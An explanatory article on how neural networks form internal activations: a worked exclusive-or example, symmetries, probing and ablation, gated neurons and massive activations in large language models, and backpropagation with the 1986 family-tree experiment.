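# Neuron activations: how neural networks form internal representations, and why these are hard to read

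## What a neural network computes and what an activation is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It takes in a list of numbers, which may encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and produces another list, such as a score for every word that could come next. In between, it calculates many other numbers, one for each of its internal units. These units are called neurons, after a loose analogy with the brain, and the number a neuron outputs for a particular input is its activation.

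Engineers choose the form of the arithmetic, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the constants until the outputs are good. Nobody decides in advance what a given activation should mean. The activations still come to carry information about the input, and interpretability researchers try to work out what that information is and what the network does with it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can record every constant and every activation in the system, but the recording is hard to understand because its contents are complex.

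### Layers, weights and the forward pass

A neural network computes in stages called layers. The first layer turns the input into a list of numbers, the second turns that list into another, and the last, the output layer, produces the answer. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, explain that the layers before it are called hidden layers because the training data specify what the output layer must produce for each example but contain no target values for any other layer. Smolensky (1988) had already noted that individual hidden units are given no target values, even during training.

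Each neuron in a hidden layer performs one small calculation:

a = f(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers from the previous layer, and w holds one weight for each of them. The expression w · x is the total you get by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The bias b is a constant that shifts this total up or down. The activation function f then turns the shifted total into the activation a. The example below shows why f has to be nonlinear. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged.

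A forward pass computes the layers in order, from input to output, without changing the weights or biases. Training sets these by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights and biases are the same for every input, but the network computes new activations each time. The activations of one layer form an activation vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

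### A network for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its value is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the inputs can compute it. When x1 is 0, the output has to rise as x2 goes from 0 to 1; when x1 is 1, the output has to fall; and a weighted sum attaches a single fixed weight to x2. If one fits such a sum to the four cases by least squares, it outputs 0.5 for all of them, as Goodfellow and colleagues show. Their solution is a network with two hidden neurons:

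h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

All the incoming weights are 1, the biases are 0 and −1, and the outgoing weights are 1 and −2. Four forward passes cover every possible input.

| Input (x1, x2) | Total entering h1 | Total entering h2 | h1 | h2 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
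| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

ReLU changes only one number in this table, the −1 in the first row. Without that change, the output would be (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x1 − x2. This is just another weighted sum, and it gives the wrong answer for (0, 0). Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU between them, any number of linear layers would likewise reduce to a single linear function.

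The two middle rows matter most. Their inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 0), sit at opposite corners of a square but need the same answer, and the hidden layer sends both to the same point, (1, 0). A weighted sum that rises with h1 and falls with h2 can then compute the output. The hidden layer keeps how many inputs are on, which is all the output depends on, but loses which ones, so no later layer can recover which of the two was on.

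Goodfellow and colleagues wrote these weights down by hand. They add that gradient descent would usually end up with a less tidy solution.

### Why the size of an activation means nothing alone

Suppose we double the weights and the bias entering h1, so that h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2), and halve its outgoing weight, so that y = ½·h1 − 2·h2. On the four inputs, h1 is now 0, 2, 2 and 4 instead of 0, 1, 1 and 2, but the output is the same in every case. This works because ReLU(s·z) = s·ReLU(z) for any positive s, so dividing the outgoing weight by s cancels the effect of multiplying the incoming weights and bias by s.

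Rescaling preserves comparisons between one neuron's activations on different inputs, but not comparisons between neurons. In both versions, h1 is twice as large for (1, 1) as for (1, 0). The difference matters when ranking neurons by importance, for example to shrink a network by deleting the least important ones. An obvious score is the variance of a neuron's activation across inputs, but *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling can put the neurons of a ReLU network in any order of variance without altering the function, as long as none of them is constant. In the exclusive-or network, h1 has variance 0.5 and h2 about 0.19. Doubling h2 raises its variance to 0.75, which puts it first. Rescaling does not change the variance multiplied by the square of the outgoing weight, which is 0.5 for h1 and 0.75 for h2 in every version.

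Other changes to the activations also leave the network's function unchanged. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and reduced a broad class of these changes to three operations: scaling activations, duplicating them across several neurons, and adding neurons whose contributions to the output cancel or vanish. They also trained two-neuron ReLU networks on exclusive-or from random starting weights, and gradient descent found six distinct solutions in two families. For each solution, they measured how similar the activation vectors were for every pair of inputs, and these similarity patterns were nearly uncorrelated between the two families. The families compute different functions that agree on the task, but with spare neurons, even networks with exactly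 the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns.

Theiss and colleagues proved, however, that under certain conditions, the equivalent networks with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases all share one similarity pattern, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the function. All six exclusive-or solutions meet these conditions. The squared weights in and out of h1 sum to 3 in the original network and to 8.25 after the doubling. A factor of 0.84 instead of 2 would give the smallest possible sum, about 2.83. A trained network may not be at that minimum, so anyone who interprets the geometry of its activations is also making an assumption about how it got its weights.

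### When activations count as a representation

Researchers often describe a network as representing something, such as the edge of an object or the grammatical number of a noun. Harding (2023) notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that machine-learning researchers frequently use "representation" for any internal activation. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe that on the most permissive reading of the term, a person's heart rate represents their excitement because the two are correlated.

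Under a stricter definition, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input only if it carries information about that property and later layers use that information to produce the output. A pattern can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1), to the exclusive-or network and give it an outgoing weight of 0. We can then read x1 from the hidden layer without error, but this information doesn't help explain what the network does, because h3 has no effect on the output.

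The use must also depend on the information the activations carry. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which a person could use to find a street or to soak up spilled milk. Only the first use depends on what the map shows. Harding adds a third condition, that the activations must be able to misrepresent the input. Without this condition, some explanations of errors would make no sense. For example, if a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, the reason could be that its activations misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb. The first two conditions are enough to distinguish a representation from a by-product.

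Testing whether activations contain information about a property is easier than testing whether the network uses it. A researcher trains a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. To test for use, the researcher has to interfere with the network. The simplest way is ablation, which means fixing a neuron's activation at a constant, running the rest of the forward pass, and seeing what happens to the output. The constant may be zero or the neuron's average activation, which is 1 for h1 and 0.25 for h2. The table gives the output y in each case.

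| Input | Intact | h1 set to 0 | h1 set to its mean | h2 set to 0 | h2 set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Setting h2 to zero makes the network's answer wrong only for the input (1, 1). That is also the only input that activates h2, so the claim that h2 represents "both inputs are on" passes both tests.

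But the result depends on which constant replaces the activation. By average squared error, zeroing h1 does more damage than zeroing h2 (1.5 against 1), while fixing each neuron at its mean reverses the order (0.5 against 0.75). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also cautions that zero is not a neutral value. In this network, zeroing h1 on the input (1, 1) creates the hidden point (0, 1), which no real input produces, so the output layer receives values outside its normal range. For larger models, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends either the mean or resampling, which means substituting the activation from a different input. Both methods keep the model closer to its usual activations and delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses an optimiser to search for the constant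 that does the least damage, which in the exclusive-or network is the mean. All of these measurements have an advantage over the raw size of an activation because rescaling a neuron does not change them.

In real language models, too, information can be present without being used. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared probes with a swapping experiment, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. For information about the object of a sentence, the swaps had the predicted effect at only a few locations in the network, and they distinguished between locations far better than the probes did. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises 2021 experiments in which Elazar and colleagues deleted the directions that carried a linguistic property from the activations and measured the change in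 behaviour, with randomly chosen directions as a control. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the task depended on it.

Ablation can also give clear positive results in large models. For each of several task domains, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons in the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the highest estimated contribution. Zeroing one domain's neurons lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points in that domain and 0.7 points elsewhere. For another domain, the drops were only 1.5 and 0.6 points. The direction of the effect was the same in every domain, whether the replacement values were zeros, means or activations from altered inputs.

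### Local and distributed codes

A representation may occupy one neuron or many. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) drew the distinction that researchers still use. In a local code, each thing has its own neuron. In a distributed code, each thing is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns for many things.

| | Local code | Distributed code |
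|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| Gorilla | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 1 |
| Teapot | 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 |

The network can learn that chimpanzees like onions by raising the weights from the active units to an output that stands for "likes onions". In the local code, the first unit gets a weight of 1, and the network learns nothing about gorillas. In the distributed code, the first three units get a weight of ⅓ each, so the output is 1 for the chimpanzee, ⅔ for the gorilla and 0 for the teapot. The inference from one ape to another follows from the overlap of their patterns and doesn't have to be programmed. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the weights from the units that all apes share go back down, and the output comes to depend mainly on the unit that distinguishes chimpanzees from other apes.

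Distributed codes also need fewer units. Ten on-off units can represent ten things in a local code, but up to 1,024 in a distributed code if each pattern represents a different thing. However, Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that overlapping patterns interfere with one another when the facts to be learned are unrelated. They also noted that one group of units cannot easily represent a chimpanzee and an onion at the same time. Their solution was to use a separate group of units for each role, one for who likes something and one for what is liked.

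Smolensky developed the distributed view in the same years. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the idea that a single neuron often carries information about several concepts goes back to his and Rumelhart's work of 1986. Distributed codes are harder to read than local ones, because a reader can label the neurons of a local code one at a time, while in a distributed code the label belongs to the pattern and a single neuron's activation is compatible with many different things. Even the exclusive-or network has some of both. The neuron h2 is a local code for "both inputs are on", but no neuron is active only when exactly one input is on. Because h1 is active when either one or both inputs are on, the reader has to look at h1 and h2 together to identify that case.

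## Neuron activations inside a language model

A large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, compared with two in the exclusive-or network, but each one still turns weighted sums of numbers into one activation. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it computes a score for each token that could come next. It does this in a series of similar stages called transformer blocks, each of which contains a layer of neurons.

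### From a token to a prediction

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that handle subject-verb agreement. They used sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", which the model has to continue with "have" rather than "has". The prediction depends on the computation at the last token, "cars".

The model first looks up the embedding of "cars", a list of numbers learned in training and the same wherever the word occurs. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, the list has 4,096 numbers. This list becomes the starting value of the residual stream at this position.

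The first block then updates the stream in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier positions. Each of its 32 attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier tokens and computes a weighted average of vectors derived from them. The second step, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, contains the neurons and processes each position separately. Only attention connects positions, so it has to carry the information that "secretaries" is plural to the position of "cars", either directly or through the tokens in between.

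Neither step overwrites the stream. Each produces a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the model adds to the numbers already there:

stream after the block = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 such blocks, each with its own weights. After the last block, the model computes the score for each vocabulary entry as a weighted sum of the stream, using a different set of learned weights for each entry. The vocabulary has 128,256 entries, according to the configuration listed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025).

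The attention step and the MLP layer receive a rescaled copy of the stream. The model divides the copy by the root mean square of its coordinates, an operation known as RMSNorm, so that the vector has a standard size however much the earlier blocks have added.

### The gated neuron

The neurons of the exclusive-or network have one set of incoming weights. Llama and many other current models use gated neurons, which have two sets and compute two weighted sums of the same input x:

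g = w_gate · x
u = w_up · x
a = SiLU(g) · u

Here g is the gate, u is the up value and a is the activation. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), also known as Swish, is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28 at z = −1.28.

Each neuron also has an output vector v, a list of 4,096 weights, and the model adds a·v to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Training fixes the vector, and the context determines how much of it the neuron adds and with which sign. The MLP output is the sum of these contributions from all the layer's neurons.

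| Gate g | Up value u | SiLU(g) | Activation a | Change to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | adds 5.72 v |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | subtracts 5.72 v |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 | subtracts 0.28 v |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 | adds 0.28 v |

With an open gate (g = 3), the neuron has a strong effect, and the up value decides its sign. With a closed gate (g = −3), the same up values have about a twentieth of the effect. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero for every negative total, but a gated neuron outputs zero only if either of its two sums is zero or the gate is so negative that the computer rounds the result to zero. A list of gated activations therefore contains hardly any zeros, and a neuron can be more or less "off".

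A closed gate doesn't guarantee a weak activation either. If g is −1.28 and u is −20, the activation is about 5.6, almost as strong as in the first row of the table. There is also evidence that models use the region below zero. In *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied a very small group of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. These neurons use the negative numbers that enter the activation function to distinguish between similar inputs, especially in early layers. Treating SiLU as ReLU would erase those differences.

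### Why each neuron has two poles

Suppose that adding v to the stream raises the score of the token "again". An activation of 5.72 then makes "again" more likely, and an activation of −5.72 makes it less likely. The inputs that cause the two activations are different as well. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to the product g·u, which we can rewrite as

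g·u = ¼ [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

For g = 3 and u = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6, close to the true value of 5.72. The activation is strongly positive when g + u is large, meaning the input lies along w_gate + w_up. It is strongly negative when g − u is large, meaning the input lies along w_gate − w_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that these two directions are approximately perpendicular, so an input can lie along one with no component along the other. They therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata calls the two signs a neuron's poles and counts the poles, rather than the neurons, that have one main job.

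The sign of an activation is only a convention, so we can't read a positive activation as "present" and a negative one as "absent". *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) points out that flipping the signs of both w_up and v doesn't change what the neuron does. Every activation changes sign, but so does v, the vector it multiplies, so the contribution to the stream stays the same.

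In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John", both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. Anyone who looked only at its largest positive activations would miss this effect.

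Sorting a neuron's activations into positive and negative can still group unrelated cases together, because a positive activation can come from two positive sums or from two negative ones, as the first and last rows of the table show. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that displays examples for each of the four sign combinations separately, and applies it to a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B. The neuron's output vector closely matches the one that the model uses to score "again", while both sets of incoming weights point the opposite way, roughly "minus again". The gate value g was positive and the up value u negative in 67.7% of the neuron's activations, even though the similar incoming weights would suggest that g and u have the same sign most of the time.

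When the gate and up values were both positive, Gerstner and Schütze saw no pattern. The strongest example was on "door" and the next on the end of "volcanoes". When the gate value was positive and the up value negative, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The connection with "again" appeared only when both values were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. The strongest of these activations often fell on words such as "once", where "again" was a plausible next word. A list of the neuron's largest positive activations would have shown the cases with no pattern and left out the ones that explain its function.

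### How many activations there are

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's 8B Llama 3 model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in total. Each neuron computes a new activation for every token, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces about 459 million activations, which take up about 0.9 gigabytes at two bytes each. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons, which produce about 6.7 million activations per token.

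Each neuron in the 8B model has three sets of 4,096 weights, one for the gate, one for the up value and one for the output vector. The model's 458,752 neurons have about 5.6 billion weights in total, or roughly 70% of the weights in the model.

All these neurons write to a stream with only 4,096 coordinates, so there are 112 output vectors for every coordinate. At most 4,096 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The neurons' output vectors therefore have to overlap, however the model is trained, and this is one of the facts behind the idea of superposition.

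Neurons are harder to count in mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP layer into many small groups of neurons, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the experts chosen for a token have a total of 4,096 neurons per layer (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*), and a shared expert also processes every token. The neurons in the other experts aren't computed, so they have no activation for that token, as opposed to a weak one.

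### Which axes have a meaning

In some language models, the activations of an MLP layer are a list of 14,336 numbers, and the residual stream is a list of 4,096. A single number in the residual stream is much less likely to have a meaning of its own than a single MLP activation.

To see why, take a stream with only two coordinates, (3, 4), and compute their weighted sum with the weights (1, 2), which is 3 + 8 = 11. Now rotate both lists by replacing each pair (p, q) with (0.6p + 0.8q, −0.8p + 0.6q). The stream becomes (5, 0) and the weights become (2.2, 0.4), but the weighted sum is still 11. This holds for every rotation and every set of weights. So if we apply the same rotation to everything that adds to the stream (the embeddings, the attention outputs and the neurons' output vectors) and to all the weights that read from it, the network still computes exactly the same function.

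RMSNorm doesn't prevent this, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, but we can multiply these factors into the next set of weights before we rotate.

The rotation changed the second coordinate of the stream from 4 to 0, but the two networks behave identically, so the coordinate's value has no significance by itself. The rotation preserves the result of reading the stream along a direction, such as the 11 in the example. Researchers therefore look for directions in the residual stream instead of labelling its coordinates one at a time.

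The same method does not work for neurons. Suppose the totals entering two ReLU neurons are 3 and −4, so the activations are (3, 0). If we rotate the totals first, they become −1.4 and −4.8, and ReLU turns both into zero. No rotation can turn (0, 0) back into (3, 0). Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, it singles out the neurons' own axes, which researchers call a privileged basis. SiLU and the multiplication by u have the same effect in a gated layer.

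We can still list the neurons in any order and rescale them through w_up and v, much as in the exclusive-or network. We can't rescale the gate weights in the same way, because doubling g doesn't double SiLU(g). So the architecture determines each neuron's axis, but not the sign or scale along it.

A privileged basis encourages features to align with its axes but doesn't guarantee that they will. Arora and colleagues offer some evidence that the axes make a difference. They compared two ways of describing how Llama 3.1 8B handles subject-verb agreement, one using neuron activations and the other using the coordinates of the MLP output. The MLP output is a weighted sum of the activations, so it contains no additional information, yet the descriptions using neurons needed about one hundredth as many units. Arora and colleagues suggest that the privileged basis is the reason, although the comparison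 doesn't isolate it from other differences between the activations and the output coordinates.

### Weak and strong activations

At any one token, most neurons activate weakly and a small minority activate strongly, either positively or negatively. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the model's error by only 2.9%.

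It isn't obvious which activations should count as strong. Because typical sizes differ a great deal between layers in some models, Shabalin and Piotrowski pick out the strongest neurons in each layer separately. Researchers can also compare an activation with others from the same neuron, either by percentile or as a fraction of the largest. Cammarata notes that percentiles are more common but is wary of applying one standard to all neurons. If a neuron fires strongly on only one token in 10,000, the top 3% of its activations cover 300 tokens in every 10,000, and 299 of them are weak. A cut-off at half the neuron's maximum would keep only the strong one, but it would depend on the largest activation in the sample.

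### Massive activations

The numbers in the residual stream can be far more unequal than this. Chen, Tian and colleagues ran 24 open models on the same 5,000 text samples for *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026). In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, about 99% of the values were smaller than 4 in absolute size, while the largest was 13,248. Under a 2024 definition, a massive activation is a value that exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median of its vector. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one. The table shows some of the measurements.

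| Model | Largest value | Median of the same vector | Ratio | Massive by the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | No |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,650 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,850 | Yes |
| Gemma3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 | Yes |

Larger models within a family usually have higher peaks, but peaks differ much more between families. They rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and fell sharply from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5. A mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 peaked at 1,512, about 23 times lower than the peak in the ordinary model of similar size. Chen and colleagues compared only two such pairs, and the models in a pair may also differ in their training.

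Every value that met the definition of a massive activation was a coordinate of the residual stream, not the output of a single neuron. The study also recorded gate values and MLP outputs, but not the neurons' activations themselves, so it does not show how large those activations can get.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to the RMSNorm and MLP weights of a single layer. Later blocks only add to the residual stream, so a huge value stays there unless one of them cancels it. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that without residual connections, when each layer's output replaces the stream instead of adding to it, massive activations still appeared in early layers but mostly did not reach later ones. A single-layer origin fits some models better than others. Chen and colleagues saw massive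 activations jump suddenly and then plateau in Qwen2.5, but grow gradually with depth in Gemma and Qwen3.5.

These huge values hardly depend on the text. They typically occur at the first token and always in the same coordinate, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as implicit bias terms, or constants. RMSNorm helps explain how a huge number can act as a constant. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is 6,400 and the others are about 5. The root mean square is then about 100, and RMSNorm divides every coordinate by it, which leaves the large one at about 64 and the others at about 0.05. The resulting vector is nearly the same whatever small values the other coordinates have.

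A constant of this kind may help attention heads. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads then put most of the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. If the vector there is always the same, the head can learn to draw almost nothing from it.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether massive activations are a side effect of using one stream for too many purposes. The experimenters trained models of 160 million and 290 million weights with a separate, protected channel for the answer. A massive activation reappeared inside that channel, again at the first token and in a fixed coordinate, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made it larger. This suggests that massive activations have a function, at least in small models. The result also qualifies the argument about rotation, because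 training can favour particular axes of the stream even though what the network computes doesn't depend on them.

Outliers can dominate an analysis of the stream as a whole. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured how many directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in a layer's vectors. In the middle layers of models with large outliers, one or two were enough. Models whose values grew gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, with a maximum of only 30 to 40 in its last layers, needed hundreds. When the outliers are large, a simple measure of similarity between two vectors may therefore reflect little more than the outlier coordinates.

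Engineers run into the same problem when they store activations with fewer bits to save memory. An 8-bit format has about 127 steps on each side of zero. If the scale has to reach 13,248, each step is about 104 wide, and every value between -52 and 52 rounds to zero. In the Qwen2.5-7B layer, that is more than 99% of the values. Methods such as QuaRot and SpinQuant address this by rotating the stream before rounding. A rotation can spread the 6,400 from the example above evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, so that it adds only 100 to the size of each. The network still computes the same function, apart from rounding errors.

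## How training turns hidden units into detectors

Goodfellow and colleagues chose the weights of the exclusive-or network by hand. Nobody could do that for the 5.6 billion weights in the neurons of an 8B Llama model. Training instead starts with small random weights, so no neuron has a particular role at first, and improves them by trial and error on examples. The method is several decades old, and one can work through it on paper for a small network.

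### Loss and gradient descent

Training needs one number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. This number is the loss. For a single output y with a target t, a common choice is half the squared difference:

E = ½ (y − t)²

An output of 1 with a target of 0 gives a loss of 0.5. With several outputs or examples, the total loss is the sum of the individual losses. The factor ½ only simplifies the derivative, which becomes y − t, the output error.

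Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step starts by computing the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. The list of these derivatives is the gradient. The step then multiplies each derivative by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight.

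Backpropagation obtains the derivatives for all the weights from one forward pass and one backward pass. Hinton (1986) points out in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* that the two passes take a similar amount of computation. Estimating the derivatives by nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the forward pass would take 8 billion forward passes per step in a model with 8 billion weights.

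### How a hidden neuron gets its share of the error

An output neuron's error is easy to compute because the neuron has a target, but a hidden neuron has no target. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986) that researchers had a simple, guaranteed learning rule for networks without hidden neurons but nothing equally powerful for networks with them. Some researchers designed the hidden features themselves, while others used rules that grouped similar inputs together, with no guarantee that the resulting features would suit the task.

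Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus. A hidden neuron can affect the loss only through the neurons it feeds into, so its share of the error, which we can call its blame, follows from theirs. For a neuron that feeds a single output, the formula is

blame = (y − t) · v · f′(z)

Here v is the neuron's outgoing weight, z is the total entering the neuron, and f′(z) is the slope of its activation function at that total. If the neuron feeds several others, one multiplies the blame of each by the connecting weight, adds the results, and then multiplies by the slope. This works layer by layer, from the output back to the input. The change in an incoming weight w is then

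change in w = −η · blame · x

where η is the learning rate and x is the number that arrived through that weight. A bias follows the same rule with x = 1.

The slope of the activation function determines which neurons can learn from an example. The slope of ReLU is 1 for a positive total and 0 for a negative one, so a neuron that is off receives no error signal and its incoming weights stay the same. The networks of 1986 used the logistic function, whose output a lies between 0 and 1 and whose slope is a(1 − a), so a neuron learns fastest when its output is near 0.5. Rumelhart and colleagues thought this made learning more stable, because neurons that are already almost fully on or off change little.

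The second formula also explains how a neuron becomes a detector. Each step adds a multiple of the current input to the neuron's incoming weights if the blame is negative, and subtracts a multiple if it is positive. Under this simple rule, the final weights are the random starting weights plus a weighted sum of the training inputs. The neuron comes to respond more to inputs for which a higher activation would have reduced the loss.

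Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams introduced back-propagation to a wide audience in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a 1986 letter to *Nature*. They credit David Parker and Yann Le Cun with independently discovering variants of it.

### One step on the exclusive-or network

Suppose the outgoing weight of h2 is −1 instead of −2, and everything else in the exclusive-or network is correct. On the input (1, 1), the activations are h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. The target is 0, so the output error is 1.

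Both neurons are on, so both slopes are 1. The blame is 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 for h1 and 1 · (−1) · 1 = −1 for h2. For an outgoing weight, the derivative is the output error times the neuron's activation. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step makes these changes:

| Quantity | Before | Derivative | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight into h1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bias of h1 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Each weight into h2 | 1 | −1 | 1.1 |
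| Bias of h2 | −1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Outgoing weight of h1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Outgoing weight of h2 | −1 | 1 | −1.1 |

On (1, 1), the activations are now 1.7 and 1.3, and the output is 0.8 · 1.7 − 1.1 · 1.3 = −0.07, which is almost right. But on (0, 1), the activations are now 0.8 and 0.2, and the output has fallen from exactly 1 to 0.42.

Only one weight was wrong, but gradient descent changed all eight numbers and moved the wrong one only a tenth of the way to −2. The gradient measures how much each weight affects the loss, which doesn't identify the wrong weight. The outgoing weight of h1 was correct, but it changed twice as much as the wrong one because h1 was twice as active. The step also damaged a good detector, h2, which had been on only when both inputs were on and now responds weakly to a single input.

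The other examples repair the damage. In the next step, suppose we add up the derivatives from all four inputs. (Doing so in the first step would have made no difference, because the other three outputs were correct and had no error to pass back.)

| Input | Target | Output at the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
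| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −0.07 | 0.63 |
| Total loss | | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) now have large errors, and h2 gets positive blame from both. This lowers h2's bias to about −1.04, so h2 is again inactive when only one input is on. The same step makes the output for (1, 1) worse, but a third step brings that output back down to 0.06. The total loss falls with each step.

Training on the input (1, 1) alone could never have made h2 detect "both inputs on", because a network that outputs 0 for everything also gets that example right. A useful hidden code emerges only when the same weights have to produce the right outputs for many examples, and a detector is one way to do that.

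The starting weights have to be random because two hidden neurons that began with identical incoming and outgoing weights would receive identical updates on every example and stay identical throughout training. Small random differences allow them to specialise, so chance helps determine which neuron detects which feature.

### The family-tree experiment

The *Nature* letter contains the first clear demonstration that this procedure can produce meaningful hidden neurons. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees of identical shape, one of 12 English people and one of 12 Italians. Given a person and one of 12 relations, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to output the matching relative or relatives. The trees contained 104 such facts, and the network was trained on 100 of them.

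Each person and each relation had a separate input neuron, so nothing in the input indicated that Colin was English, was Charlotte's brother or belonged to the youngest generation. The 24 person inputs fed into only six hidden neurons, too few for each person to have one. Another six hidden neurons received the relation inputs. Two more hidden layers, of 12 and six neurons, combined the information and passed it to 24 output neurons, one for each possible answer.

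After 1,500 passes through the training facts, three of the six person neurons had clear roles. One distinguished English people from Italians. Another encoded the person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the neurons did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had very similar patterns. Much of what the network learned about one family therefore carried over to the other.

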